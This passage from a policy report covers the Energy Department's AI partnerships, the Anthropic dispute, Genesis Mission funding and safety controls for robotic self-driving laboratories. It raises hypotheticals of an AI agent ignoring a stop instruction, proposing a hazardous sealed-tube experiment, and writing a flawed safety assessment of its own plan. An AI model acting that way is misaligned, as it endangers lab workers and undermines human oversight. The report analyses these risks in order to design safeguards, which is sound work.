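With the move, open research also lost an existing computer to weapons work. Los Alamos planned a replacement for basic science in 2026, so the loss may be temporary.

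### A classified cloud from Amazon

In January 2026 NNSA began paying AWS for a pilot called the Genesis Demonstrator. FedScoop's *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot* reported that the $10 million came from the weapons account and was part of a $30 million contract expected to run until 2027. An NNSA spokesperson said the pilot would test basic AI concepts in a classified cloud and help design the agency's larger Genesis effort. Some of the Genesis Mission is therefore weapons spending, though the $10 million is a tiny part of the weapons budget.

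On 30 June, NNSA (2026) announced the first cloud authorised across its sites to handle Secret/Restricted Data, a category that includes secrets of nuclear weapon design. AWS collaborated on the cloud, which connects laboratories, plants and other sites so that designers and factory engineers can use the same tools. For example, if an engineer at Sandia changed a switch, the plant that makes it could work from the same digital design. The cloud will also run NNSA's first Genesis projects.

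Los Alamos operates Venado itself, whereas NNSA's new cloud relies on Amazon's infrastructure. A technical fault at Amazon or a contract dispute with the company could therefore affect many sites at once. NNSA could use models from several AI developers to protect itself against trouble with any one of them, but this would not protect it against trouble with the cloud if all the models ran on it.

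### The dispute with Anthropic

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Defense Department had wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic had refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Trump gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase Claude out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to stop doing business with it.

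The order covered laboratories that were not involved in the dispute. Claude was available throughout Livermore and at Berkeley, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). Hegseth's instruction created a further difficulty for the weapons laboratories, which do a good deal of work for the Defense Department. *Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026) describes federally funded laboratories that did not know whether they could continue using Claude. Research organisations were responding by freezing new uses of it, separating accounts by contract and testing other models.

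*Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". That review would have included the nuclear classifier, so a dispute over military uses also put a safety project at risk.

Anthropic sued on 9 March, and its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) names the Energy Department among the defendants. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin blocked the President's order and Hegseth's designation of the company as a supply chain risk. Her ruling did not require the government to use Claude, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*. In August she permanently barred the designation. In September an appeals court upheld a separate designation made under a different law, so the Defense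 Department can keep removing Anthropic's products from its systems.

No public record seems to confirm that Livermore or Berkeley lost access to Claude. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* reports that the Energy Department did not respond to questions about its plans to phase out the model. The dispute put laboratory work at risk and forced the department to review its contracts, but it is unknown whether any research stopped as a result.

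In a second episode in June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to keep its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from all foreign nationals, including those in the United States. Anthropic responded by turning off both models for every customer, and restored them after the department lifted the restriction on 30 June, 18 days later. Any laboratory using either model through Anthropic's service would have lost access to it during that time.

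In both episodes, the threat to the supply came from the government itself, not from the higher prices, technical failures or bankruptcy that people usually worry about when they depend on a supplier. Carefully choosing a reliable company would not have prevented either episode.

Running a model on a laboratory's own computer partly protects the laboratory from losing access to it. In the *Anthropic v. DOW summary judgment order* (2026), Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic has no access to its technology once a customer has deployed it in a national security system. A supplier in that position cannot switch off, repair or update the model remotely, so the laboratory has to install each new version itself or keep using an older one. A presidential order could still require the laboratory to stop using the model.

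The difficulty of switching models depends on how people use them. About 100 engineers at the Treasury had used Anthropic's products to write code, and a spokesman told FedScoop that they moved easily to OpenAI's and Google's. Two chatbots at NASA had no obvious replacement. A scientist who has checked one model's predictions against years of experimental data would have to repeat the checks on another, because it will make different mistakes. Livermore at least had other models available, since laboratory staff already used OpenAI's for hundreds of applications.

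The department also needs to know where its staff use a given model. Federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, but these omit most research and national security work. The inventories may also list a tool under AWS or Palantir without mentioning that it runs on Claude. A laboratory could believe it had stopped using a company's model and still depend on it through another vendor's software.

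### What the companies gained

The companies gained customers, but laboratory sales can't be a large share of their revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $14 billion in February 2026 and had passed $47 billion by May, according to the Congressional Research Service. Even the Defense Department's agreement with Anthropic, capped at $200 million, was small by comparison.

Expertise and reputation were probably worth more to the model developers. OpenAI wrote that its science programme depends on close work with experts and access to first-rate scientific infrastructure, both of which the laboratories have. A company can also cite its model's use by nuclear weapons scientists to reassure a bank or hospital that doubts its security. Livermore's chief technology officer praised Claude in Anthropic's announcement, and the director of the Idaho laboratory praised AWS on the company's blog.

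Amazon had a more ordinary commercial interest, since NNSA paid it and may need its cloud for years. In November 2025 Amazon promised to spend $50 billion on AI and supercomputing infrastructure for the federal government, about twice the administration's 2026 request for the whole weapons programme. To earn back that spending, it needs agencies to move their work to its machines.

### What the department gained

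NNSA's head, Brandon Williams, explained the department's interest in the partnerships at an AWS conference in Washington on the day NNSA announced the classified cloud. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* quotes him as saying, "The U.S. government can no longer set the pace". His agency had been the world's leading customer for supercomputers for 30 years, but industry now spends far more on AI than the government does. Williams said that government projects isolated from industry fall behind, and argued that NNSA could not keep up if it kept taking five to seven years to buy technology.

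Venado gives his argument some support, since OpenAI's models were running on it seven months after Los Alamos announced the agreement. But the laboratory already owned the computer, so those seven months can't be fairly compared with the five to seven years for a complete purchase. Faster installation also doesn't show that the research went faster. Webster reported in January 2026 that Los Alamos was ahead of schedule on several weapons tasks, but he did not attribute this to AI.

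Williams is right that the department could not have built a comparable general model, since Congress had funded so little of its AI plan. But the government can still bargain hard over how it uses AI, so his claim that it could no longer "set the terms" goes too far. The government owns the weapons data, decides which networks may hold it and can choose among suppliers. When Anthropic refused its terms, the Defense Department found eight other companies for its classified systems by May 2026.

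NNSA seems to want a closer relationship with AI companies than a normal purchase involves. In a request to industry that closed in January 2026, it asked for long-term partners to help develop "self-improving AI models" for physics and engineering. To keep pace with companies on such systems, NNSA would need to know when to slow down, and Williams's river metaphor includes no reason to slow down.

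### Conflicts of interest and what the public learned

Most published objections concern how the government treats its suppliers. The Congressional Research Service reports that trade groups thought the action against Anthropic would discourage innovation, and that former defense officials told Congress that no serious investor could build on such a market. Critics of the June export restriction also found the government's reversal of it opaque.

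The laboratories also face a conflict of interest that this criticism leaves out. Despite its duty of independence, a laboratory may test a company's model for dangerous abilities while thousands of the laboratory's staff rely on that model, a company executive praises the laboratory in a press release, and the department counts the company's free credits as a success. These ties can influence the result even if everyone acts honestly, because a tester who finds a serious fault may create a problem for colleagues who use the model. The department could reduce this pressure by assigning the testing to a laboratory that does not use the model, and by publishing what each company contributes and receives.

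Personal ties also deserve disclosure. Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, used to lead research at IBM, one of the 24 signatories. That background is natural for the job and is not evidence of favouritism. The connection would matter more if the department awarded IBM a large contract without open competition.

The public case for the partnerships is that laboratories learn things about AI safety that companies could not find out alone. The nuclear classifier is the best example, though some specialists doubt its value. Heidy Khlaaf, a nuclear safety expert at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, calls it "security theater". In the institute's *Anthropic has a plan*, she argues that the classifier has nothing to protect, because a model that never had access to nuclear secrets cannot reveal them.

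Khlaaf's objection is strong against the idea that Claude might recite a classified document, but weaker if a model can combine public facts into an answer that happens to be secret. Webster evidently took that possibility seriously when he wanted Venado on a secure network. His remark is only weak evidence against Khlaaf, though, because staff can also give a model secret data on a classified network.

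The partnerships have produced little safety knowledge that outsiders can use. The Los Alamos biology experiment was published without its success rates, and the feedback from the AI Jam went to the developers. The need for secrecy cannot explain all of this, because many of the scientists at the AI Jam work in fields such as materials and climate, where publishing a list of the models' common errors would endanger nobody.

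## The Genesis Mission, November 2025 to December 2026

The AI companies' agreements with the laboratories now mostly contribute to the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created on 24 November 2025. His executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The press release *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (White House, 2025) instead cites the Apollo programme as the inspiration.

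Each of those projects had one goal that anyone could check, a working bomb for the Manhattan Project and a man on the Moon for Apollo. Genesis has 26 challenges, which range from fusion power to forecasting water supplies. According to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the think tank IFP, they come largely from work already under way at the laboratories. The order provides no money of its own.

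The President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, prefers to compare the initiative with the years after 1945, when Vannevar Bush persuaded the government to fund science on a large scale. Riddle (2026), in *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science*, asked Patrick McCray, a historian of science, about that comparison. McCray had compared Roosevelt's and Trump's letters to their science advisers. Roosevelt wrote of a war against disease, and McCray found little of that in Trump's letter. He thought the language around the initiative put much more emphasis on getting ahead.

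### What the order sets up

The order requires the Energy Secretary to build an "American Science and Security Platform" that combines the laboratories' supercomputers and commercial cloud computing with federal scientific data, AI models for particular sciences, AI agents, and equipment for automated experiments and manufacturing. An agent might search old data for promising battery materials, test them in simulations, send the best candidates to a robotic laboratory, and use the results to choose the next batch.

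Energy Secretary Chris Wright is responsible for the platform, and Under Secretary Darío Gil runs the mission day to day. Kratsios provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies.

The order sets a series of deadlines, counted from the day Trump signed it.

| Deadline | Task | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days: 23 January 2026 | Send the White House a list of at least 20 challenges | The department announced 26 in February; the date it sent the list is not public |
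| 90 days: 22 February | Identify available computers, storage and networks | Unreported |
| 120 days: 24 March | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more securely | Unreported |
| 240 days: 22 July | Review the laboratories' capacity for AI-directed experiments and manufacturing | Unreported |
| 270 days: 21 August | Seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge | Probably met: the department unveiled a platform and in July offered it to grant winners |
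| One year: 24 November | Report to the President | Unreported |

An "unreported" document is not necessarily late, because the order never requires the department to publish these documents, and the annual report goes to the President. The 270-day deadline is also easy to meet, because the Secretary only had to "seek to" demonstrate an initial capability. In February Gil promised to show "quite a lot of results this year", according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*. The platform appeared, but no public account seems to identify a challenge on which the department had demonstrated it by 21 August.

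### Safeguards in the order

The order requires the platform to meet federal standards for cybersecurity, classification and supply chains. Outside partners must follow "uniform and stringent" rules on access to data, including privacy and export controls, and the department must vet everyone who wants to use the platform.

These rules are meant to keep out spies, thieves and hackers. They don't govern what an AI system may do once an authorised scientist has started it, and the order doesn't set any requirements for how AI systems behave. It doesn't require anyone to test an agent before it controls equipment, limit the actions it can take, or make sure a person can stop it. The annual report must cover six subjects, including partnerships and scientific results, but accidents and near misses are not among them.

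In surety terms, the order addresses security but not safety. A vetted chemist on a secure network could give an agent a legitimate task, and the agent could direct a robot to heat a mixture past the point where it decomposes. Everyone would still have complied with the order.

The order comes closest to addressing safety in its requirement that the 240-day review of robotic laboratories cover "the related technical and operational standards needed". A conscientious reviewer could take that phrase to include safety. Presidents also normally leave such details to departments, and the existing rules on hazardous buildings and worker safety still apply. But safe and trustworthy AI was one of the four parts of FASST, the department's unfunded 2024 AI plan. LawAI, a legal research group, saw the order as an opportunity to modernise oversight of research that could be put to harmful use.

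Gil's public remarks are mostly about security too. He told FedScoop that every part of the project has a red team, which attacks the system with AI, and a blue team, which defends it. This is good practice against intruders. At a Washington think tank in February, he acknowledged that many people in AI worry about scaling up these systems quickly. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026), he expected to win them over by showing what AI can do for fusion and quantum computing. A fusion breakthrough would show that the systems are useful, but it would not address the worry about whether people can control them.

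### The $5 billion and the grants

On 22 July 2026 Kratsios announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments at a summit in Washington. Over 15 agencies will contribute research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and facilities, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Congress had not appropriated $5 billion for Genesis, and some of the contributions are not cash. It is unclear how much of the total the agencies would have spent on similar research anyway. In February Gil had declined to say what the mission would cost.

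By November, industry partners had pledged $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other support, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The consortium had grown from about 40 members in July to about 70.

The Energy Department began its grants in December 2025 with $320 million for AI projects, mostly at the laboratories (Zhang 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). In March 2026 it opened a competition for another $293 million. Small "Phase I" projects would receive $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, and large "Phase II" projects would run for three years (FedScoop, *Energy Department sets up $293M funding opportunity for Genesis Mission teams*).

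The Department of Energy received more than 5,000 applications, according to E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research*, and in July it selected 278 of them, or about one in 18. Universities lead 168 of these projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest is a three-year, $60 million effort to build nuclear facilities faster and run them more cheaply and safely.

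On 8 October the Department of Energy added 12 large projects worth $159 million and six small ones, which brought the first-year total to 297. In *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), the department presents them as "Super Intelligence for science", using its new term for AI.

UA.News' *US DOE announces $159M in AI grants for science*, a second-hand report, puts the total for the 297 grants at $434 million. This is plausible because about 280 small grants at the advertised size would cost between $140 million and $210 million, on top of the $159 million and $60 million. If the total is right, 13 projects received about half of the money.

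### How much of it is AI safety

None of the 12 large projects from October is about AI safety, judging by their titles and summaries. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026) describes them all. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a "digital twin", a computer model of a particular machine, for its fusion device. Other teams will work on geothermal reservoirs, enzymes, rare-earth elements, quantum computers and particle accelerators. Argonne's AI4HPC, which will use AI to write, speed up and verify scientific software, is the closest to AI reliability. But it is about whether a program computes the right answer, rather than how an agent behaves when it runs into an obstacle.

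None of the $159 million in these 12 awards therefore goes to AI safety. The share for all 297 projects can't be calculated from the July announcement, because it groups them by who leads them, not by subject. Titles can also be misleading. Berkeley's "Safely Storing Nuclear Waste with Advanced 3D Models", which MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* mentions, uses models to make waste safer and doesn't study whether the models are safe.

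The science projects surely include some reliability work, since a physicist who trains a model on simulations has to check for errors that affect her result before she publishes. But no one has funded her to test whether the agent on the shared platform would ignore an instruction to stop.

### NNSA's part

The American Institute of Physics lists national security as one of the mission's three main aims, alongside energy and basic discovery. The 2025 budget law that paid for the civilian science cloud also gave NNSA $115 million for AI. That is about 0.6% of the $19.3 billion weapons account for 2025, so Genesis has hardly changed what NNSA spends money on.

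IFP's summary of the challenges includes cheaper stockpile stewardship, "deploying more and better nuclear weapons", faster detection of nuclear threats, and digitising old nuclear records. NNSA's Genesis projects will run on its classified cloud. Its laboratories also compete for the open grants, and Los Alamos leads seven of the July projects. One is an autonomous AI system for qualifying nuclear fuel, which means establishing that it is fit for use in a reactor.

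The fuel project falls outside surety, whose digital assurance rules would plausibly cover only AI tools used on weapons. The executive order doesn't mention surety, change it, or apply anything like it to the rest of the platform, so a civilian project depends on the ordinary rules for buildings, workers and computers.

### Can science become twice as productive in ten years?

The department's best-known aim for Genesis is to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade". Physics Today's *FYI science policy briefs* (2026) quotes the phrase from a department press release. It does not appear in the executive order. Doubling in ten years requires growth of about 7.2% a year.

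Productivity is output divided by what went into it, so twice as many discoveries from twice the budget would not raise it. To tell whether it has met its productivity aim, the department needs a way to count results, a record of the money and hours behind them, and a starting year. It has explicit targets for some challenges, such as halving the time that nuclear power projects take and cutting operating costs by more than half. IFP found that other challenges lack such targets and urged Congress to ask for them.

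The easiest things to count are poor measures. AI makes papers quicker to write, so the number of papers could double without a single extra discovery. The time between asking a question and getting a tested answer would be better, though here too a spectacular improvement in one step can mean little overall. In February Gil predicted that AI could speed up research a hundredfold. If AI does one step 100 times faster, and that step used to take half of the project, the whole project goes about twice as fast:

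1 / (0.5 + 0.5/100) ≈ 1.98

Eliminating a step that takes a tenth of a project's time makes the project about 11% faster. Fermilab's new project aims to cut some chip design from months to minutes, but a factory still has to make the chip and somebody has to test it.

Measuring the effect of Genesis also requires estimating what would have happened without it, because AI tools are improving everywhere and scientists outside the programme use them too. The department could make a reasonable comparison from its own files by following applicants who narrowly won a grant and those who narrowly missed one. Experts could then judge both groups' results without knowing who had won. The small grants will mostly finish in spring 2027, so a first attempt is months away.

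So far the mission's achievements are mainly preparations. FedScoop's account of the first year lists the platform, the grants, the partners, and hundreds of datasets that laboratory teams have cleaned up for AI. Gil said that much work on data and instruments remained. These preparations are a respectable year's work, but they don't yet show any rise in productivity. The grants are only a few months old, so it would be unfair to expect a discovery from them.

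The aim could also work against safety, depending on how the department measures progress toward it. A safety review takes time and money and usually produces no publishable result, so it lowers productivity on any simple count, which leaves out any accidents the review prevents. A manager judged on results per dollar would have a reason to shorten the review, even if nobody told him to.

### Did Genesis take money from other research?

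Researchers began to worry before the first grants. In late 2025 the department announced new offices without explaining how it would form them, and Adrian Cho reported fears that it would carve them out of the Office of Science. "We can't abandon the rest of science," one longtime observer told him. In 2026 the Office of Science merged its high energy physics and nuclear physics offices, according to AIP. All the physicists ScienceInsider interviewed at the time expected Genesis to squeeze their programmes, according to an extract on the forum Democratic Underground.

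*The DOE's AI Pivot Is Starving Traditional Research*, a post on Granted AI's commercial blog for grant seekers, is the bluntest in claiming that Genesis has no new appropriations and draws on the existing Office of Science budget. This is mostly right. IFP, which is more sympathetic to the mission, also traces most of the money to the department's regular budget and to funds that laboratories set aside for their own research. But the 2025 budget law added $150 million for civilian work and $115 million for NNSA.

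Gil "pushed back" on reports that his office was diverting research funds, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 20 November 2026). The figures in the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Request Narrative Funding by Congressional Control* give his position some support for 2026, but not for what the administration requested for 2027.

| Millions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
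|---|---|---|---|
| High energy physics research | 849 | 861 | 710 |
| Nuclear physics operation and maintenance | 716 | 711 | 591 |
| Fusion energy sciences | 790 | 806 | 755 |

Congress kept all three budgets roughly level in 2026, so Genesis did not shrink them, but it could still have displaced other work within each one. If the physics office pays for an AI accelerator project and turns down a neutrino experiment, its total stays the same. The neutrino team could fairly say that Genesis had taken its grant, even if the accelerator project also fairly counts as physics. The department could resolve much of this question by publishing how much each office spent on Genesis awards and how many ordinary grants it renewed.

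Farren Isaacs, a genome engineer at Yale, learned in January 2026 that the federal programme behind a grant he was trying to renew was ending. He then won Genesis money to design synthetic genomes with AI. Isaacs told Riddle that he was fortunate because his laboratory was already developing AI for this purpose. A good scientist whose work had no use for AI would have had no project to submit for Genesis funding.

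The 2027 request is stronger evidence of the administration's priorities. It would have cut the physics lines above by about 17% each while giving $1.2 billion to a new office for AI and quantum computing. Biological and environmental research faced the deepest cut in the Office of Science, including closing a facility that measures the atmosphere, according to AIP. Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under Biden, told Tech Policy Press in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that Genesis should be part of a larger research portfolio, not a substitute for other agencies' work.

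Both chambers of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion request. House appropriators supported Genesis but asked for more detail on its costs and infrastructure, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU 2026). A Senate draft in November capped Genesis work across three offices at about $468 million. "We are limited by funding," Gil told FedScoop that month. The laboratories were then working at 2026 spending levels under a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December.

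## Laboratories run by AI and robots, and how their hazards are controlled

While Congress debated how much to spend on Genesis, several of the department's laboratories were already letting software choose experiments and robots carry them out. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a wrong command to a machine in such a "self-driving laboratory" can do more harm than a false statement, because it can break equipment, waste scarce material or endanger people.

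Civilian laboratories like these fall outside surety and rely on ordinary worker safety rules, which the department wrote when people still planned every experiment.

### How the loop works

A self-driving laboratory proposes an experiment, checks it, runs it, measures the result, updates its plans and starts again. The best-known example is Berkeley's A-Lab, which makes inorganic powders by mixing and baking ingredients. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes 17 days of its operation.

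1. **Propose.** Researchers gave the system 58 target compounds. For each one, a model trained on published recipes suggested up to five sets of ingredients, and a second model chose the furnace temperature.
2. **Check.** Most of the checking took place beforehand, when the researchers chose the targets. They ruled out radioactive elements, mercury, arsenic, anything likely to react with air, and sulfides, which they were wary of handling. They did allow lead, which several of the targets contained.
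3. **Run.** Robots weighed the powders, mixed them with ethanol, dried them and loaded them into one of four furnaces, usually for four hours at full temperature.
4. **Measure.** Another robot ground up the product and put it in an X-ray machine. Crystals scatter X-rays in characteristic patterns, and software used the pattern to work out which compounds were present and how much of each.
5. **Update.** If the target made up less than half of the product, an algorithm looked for a recipe that avoided the reactions that had gone wrong. This improved the yield for nine targets, six of which had produced nothing at first.

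A person could intervene at any of these steps, but the software moved from one recipe to the next by itself. People chose the targets, filled the powder bottles and took over the analysis when the software could not interpret a pattern.

By 2026 the A-Lab often ran with nobody in the room. If a rack jams or a sample spills, the robots stop and a graduate student gets an alert, according to *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026). The student can log in from home, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem.

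Stopping the robot is the right response to a jammed rack, but it does less to control a chemical hazard. A furnace stays hot after the robot arm stops, and a reaction that produces heat can speed up if the stirrer stops too. Someone therefore has to work out in advance how to stop safely at each step.

### What the A-Lab actually made

The A-Lab's developers reported that it had made 41 of the 58 compounds, or 71%. It tested 355 recipes, about 21 a day, and 37% of them produced their target.

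Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised "very serious problems" with the analysis soon after the paper appeared, according to Chemistry World. He then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others in a full review of the results. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials.

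They found that the proposed compound fit the X-ray data very poorly in half of the 36 syntheses that the A-Lab's developers had classed as full successes. The most common error, in two thirds of the 36, was failing to rule out a known, disordered version of the predicted compound. In one prediction, for example, magnesium and nickel atoms each occupy their own fixed positions, but chemists already knew a compound with the same formula in which the two metals are mixed at random. The developers had not shown that they had made the ordered version, so the simpler explanation was that the robots had made the known one. Five other products were probably relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

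Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, conceded early on that a human could analyse the X-ray data better, but said the purpose was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, according to VentureBeat's *AI Meets Materials Science*. The formal correction in *Nature* took about two years to appear. In it, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (*Author Correction*) reported reanalysing the patterns by hand and confirming 36 of 40 successes, with four inconclusive. They also dropped another compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. That leaves 36 confirmed successes from 57 targets, or 63%.

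They also wrote that "novel" meant new to the platform, not necessarily new to science. This is hard to reconcile with the original paper, which said that, as far as they knew, 52 of the 58 targets had no earlier published synthesis.

The critics were right about novelty, but it is less clear whether the robots usually made the right compound. The critics had to reconstruct the data from published graphs and did not claim their fits were definitive, while the developers had the original measurements and outside reviewers checked their reanalysis. But even careful analysis of X-ray patterns alone often cannot distinguish an ordered compound from a disordered one.

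Misidentifying a product is also a safety problem, because the software plans its next experiment from the last result and a technician will look up the product's hazards under the name the software gave it.

### Powders, polymers and microbes in 2026

The A-Lab now works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Sisson. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes a version inside a glovebox, a sealed chamber that keeps out air. With the help of AI agents, it produced 352 samples of materials that the 2023 system had to avoid because they react with air. The glovebox is a sensible engineered barrier, but the lab now relies on equipment that can leak, where it previously avoided these materials.

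A Genesis project will let a team of AI agents propose, test and refine ideas in the A-Lab, according to Berkeley Lab's *Genesis Mission Projects*.

Other laboratories are automating polymer research and microbiology. *Materials Informatics* (2026) lists Argonne's Polybot, which makes polymers. Argonne also uses software called BacterAI to study what limits the growth of microbes. The software can order new experiments in minutes instead of days, according to the Department of Energy's *Achieving AI Driven Autonomous Laboratories*. In Washington State, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) has commissioned the Anaerobic Microbial Phenotyping Platform, or AMP2, an automated laboratory for microbes that live without oxygen. PNNL expects it to help researchers use these microbes to make fuels and chemicals.

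AMP2 is part of the Orchestrated Platform for Autonomous Laboratories (OPAL), which links PNNL with Argonne, Berkeley and Oak Ridge. Oak Ridge contributes a laboratory for measuring plants, and PNNL is writing agents that it calls the platform's "central nervous system" (PNNL, 2026). Argonne's robots will clone genes and produce and purify proteins (Argonne National Laboratory's *Orchestrated Platform for Autonomous Laboratories*). The Genesis Mission is also paying Carnegie Mellon University to work with Argonne and Livermore to build agents that coordinate robotic laboratories "with minimal human involvement" (Carnegie Mellon University's *Connecting Autonomous Laboratories to Speed Scientific Advancement*).

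These networks complicate safety review because an agent at one laboratory could send instructions to a robot at a second laboratory, which a different contractor runs under its own safety programme. The laboratory with the robot should make the final decision on whether to carry out the instructions, since its staff know what else is in the room.

People still do some of the checking. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that PNNL's AutoLabs turns a scientist's goal into instructions for a robot and corrects some of its own mistakes, but still needs an expert in the loop.

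### The safety rules that apply

The main rule is 10 CFR Part 851, the department's worker safety regulation. The version in force before the department's recent changes required contractors to identify the hazards of each activity and choose controls in an order of preference much like the one for positive measures in weapons work. It also let workers refuse a task they reasonably believed put them in imminent danger, and stop work if they found others in such danger.

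The department's contracts also require "integrated safety management", which the department adopted in the 1990s after the Safety Board recommended it. Staff define the work, analyse its hazards, set controls, do the work within those controls, and use what they learn to improve the next job. In practice, a researcher describes a planned experiment, safety specialists review it, and a manager authorises it. The controls may include limits on the amount of flammable liquid kept in a room, or an interlock, a device that blocks an action until a condition is met. An interlock can keep a robot arm from moving while its enclosure is open.

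Robots make some hazards easier to control, because fewer people are near the furnace when something goes wrong. But workers' right to stop work is of little use when a laboratory runs overnight with nobody there to smell an ammonia leak. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework by researchers in China, similarly argues that because a trained chemist notices the signs of a reaction getting out of control, designers have to build that ability into a laboratory that runs without one.

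### Can a review cover software that changes the procedure?

Approval of one recipe doesn't cover the next one an agent invents. If every new recipe needed its own review, the A-Lab would have to conduct about 21 reviews a day and would lose most of its speed. The practical alternative is to approve a range of experiments and let the agent choose freely within it.

*Safe-SDL* calls this range an "operational design domain", a term from self-driving cars. It can include maximum temperatures and pressures, chemicals that must stay apart, and areas a robot arm may not enter. The system first simulates each action, including the intermediate stages, and tests the result against the limits. If the action passes, the hardware carries it out while sensors check for anything the simulation did not predict. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) applies the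 idea to a laboratory robot, with machine-readable limits on container volume, stirring speed and chemical combinations. Scientists can then review a reconstruction of each run that matches the code to video of the robot.

Every combination inside the approved range has to be safe, and there can be a great many. The A-Lab's dataset in *The Precursor Genome* contains 1,035 reactions between pairs of ingredients. Its 46 ingredients form 1,035 possible pairs, so the robots seem to have tried them all. The same ingredients form 15,180 groups of three. A table of forbidden pairs is manageable, but it would miss a hazard that appears only when three ingredients are combined.

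*Safe-SDL* adds a last filter, called a control barrier function, which adjusts a command as little as possible to keep the equipment within its limits. Suppose a furnace must stay below 1,100°C. One simple filter would allow it to heat no faster, in degrees per minute, than

0.1 × (1,100 − current temperature)

At the A-Lab's usual rate of 15°C a minute, the filter would start slowing the heating at 950°C. It would allow 10°C a minute at 1,000°C and only 1°C a minute at 1,090°C, so the furnace would approach the limit without crossing it. The filter can do this because it controls the heater. It would fail if the sample started producing heat faster than the equipment could remove it, because by then no available command would be safe. *Safe-SDL* explicitly assumes that the controls have enough influence over whatever has to stay safe, but nobody can be sure of this for a material that has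 never been made.

The framework is less convincing on when to give the machines more autonomy. It would let a system move from constant human monitoring to independent work within set limits after a long enough record without incidents, typically hundreds of successful operations. With 300 clean runs, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. The A-Lab could complete those runs in about two weeks, but at that pace a 1% failure rate would mean a failure roughly every five days. That may be tolerable for spilled powder but not for explosions. The record is also weak evidence of how safe new kinds of experiment would be.

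A safety review can therefore cover software that changes the procedure, provided that the limits hold whatever the software proposes and that the software cannot change them. If reviewers relied on the software's judgment instead, they would have to repeat the review whenever someone installed a new model. *Safe-SDL* reports significant failures by current AI models on a laboratory safety test. Newer models may do better, but limits that depend on a model's performance provide weak protection.

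### An experiment in a sealed tube

One of the A-Lab's failures shows how a sensible idea can create a hazard. The lab failed every time it tried to make a calcium chromium phosphate because the ammonium phosphate in the recipe broke down and evaporated above 450°C. Suppose an agent at another laboratory read this and proposed heating the mixture to 600°C in a sealed glass tube to keep the phosphate from escaping.

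The danger is pressure. When 1.15 grams of ammonium dihydrogen phosphate breaks down completely, it gives off at least 0.02 moles of ammonia and steam. In a 20-millilitre tube, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of

0.02 × 8.31 × 873 / 0.00002 ≈ 7.3 million pascals

This is about 72 times atmospheric pressure, and an ordinary glass tube would probably burst. The safest response is to remove the hazard by choosing a phosphate without ammonium. If the laboratory needs both the ammonium phosphate and a closed tube, it could use three controls.

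The engineered limit would be a cap with a valve that opens at a low pressure and vents the gas into an extraction hood. The furnace's temperature cut-off would not help, because 600°C is well within its normal range. The safeguard fails if phosphate condenses in the valve and blocks it, or if a technician runs out of vented caps and uses a plain one.

A software check would calculate how much gas the ingredients could release and reject the plan if the tube could not hold it. A table of forbidden chemical pairs would miss this hazard because it comes from one ingredient and its container. The calculation fails if the program treats an ingredient missing from its database as harmless, or if someone has put the wrong powder in the bottle.

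Finally, a chemist would have to approve the plan. Osprey, one of the systems that *Safe-SDL* reviews, requires this approval before an agent can use any hardware, and gives the reviewer a safety assessment with the plan. An experienced chemist who saw "ammonium" and "sealed" together would probably object. But she might miss the combination in the twentieth plan of the day, especially if the agent's explanation was mostly about improving the yield. If the agent also wrote the safety assessment, the assessment could repeat the plan's mistake.

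Neither the software check nor the chemist would catch the mislabelled bottle, because both rely on the label. The valve works whatever is in the tube, so the laboratory should put the most effort into the valve and into making sure the robot can pick up only vented caps.

### The robotic laboratory review

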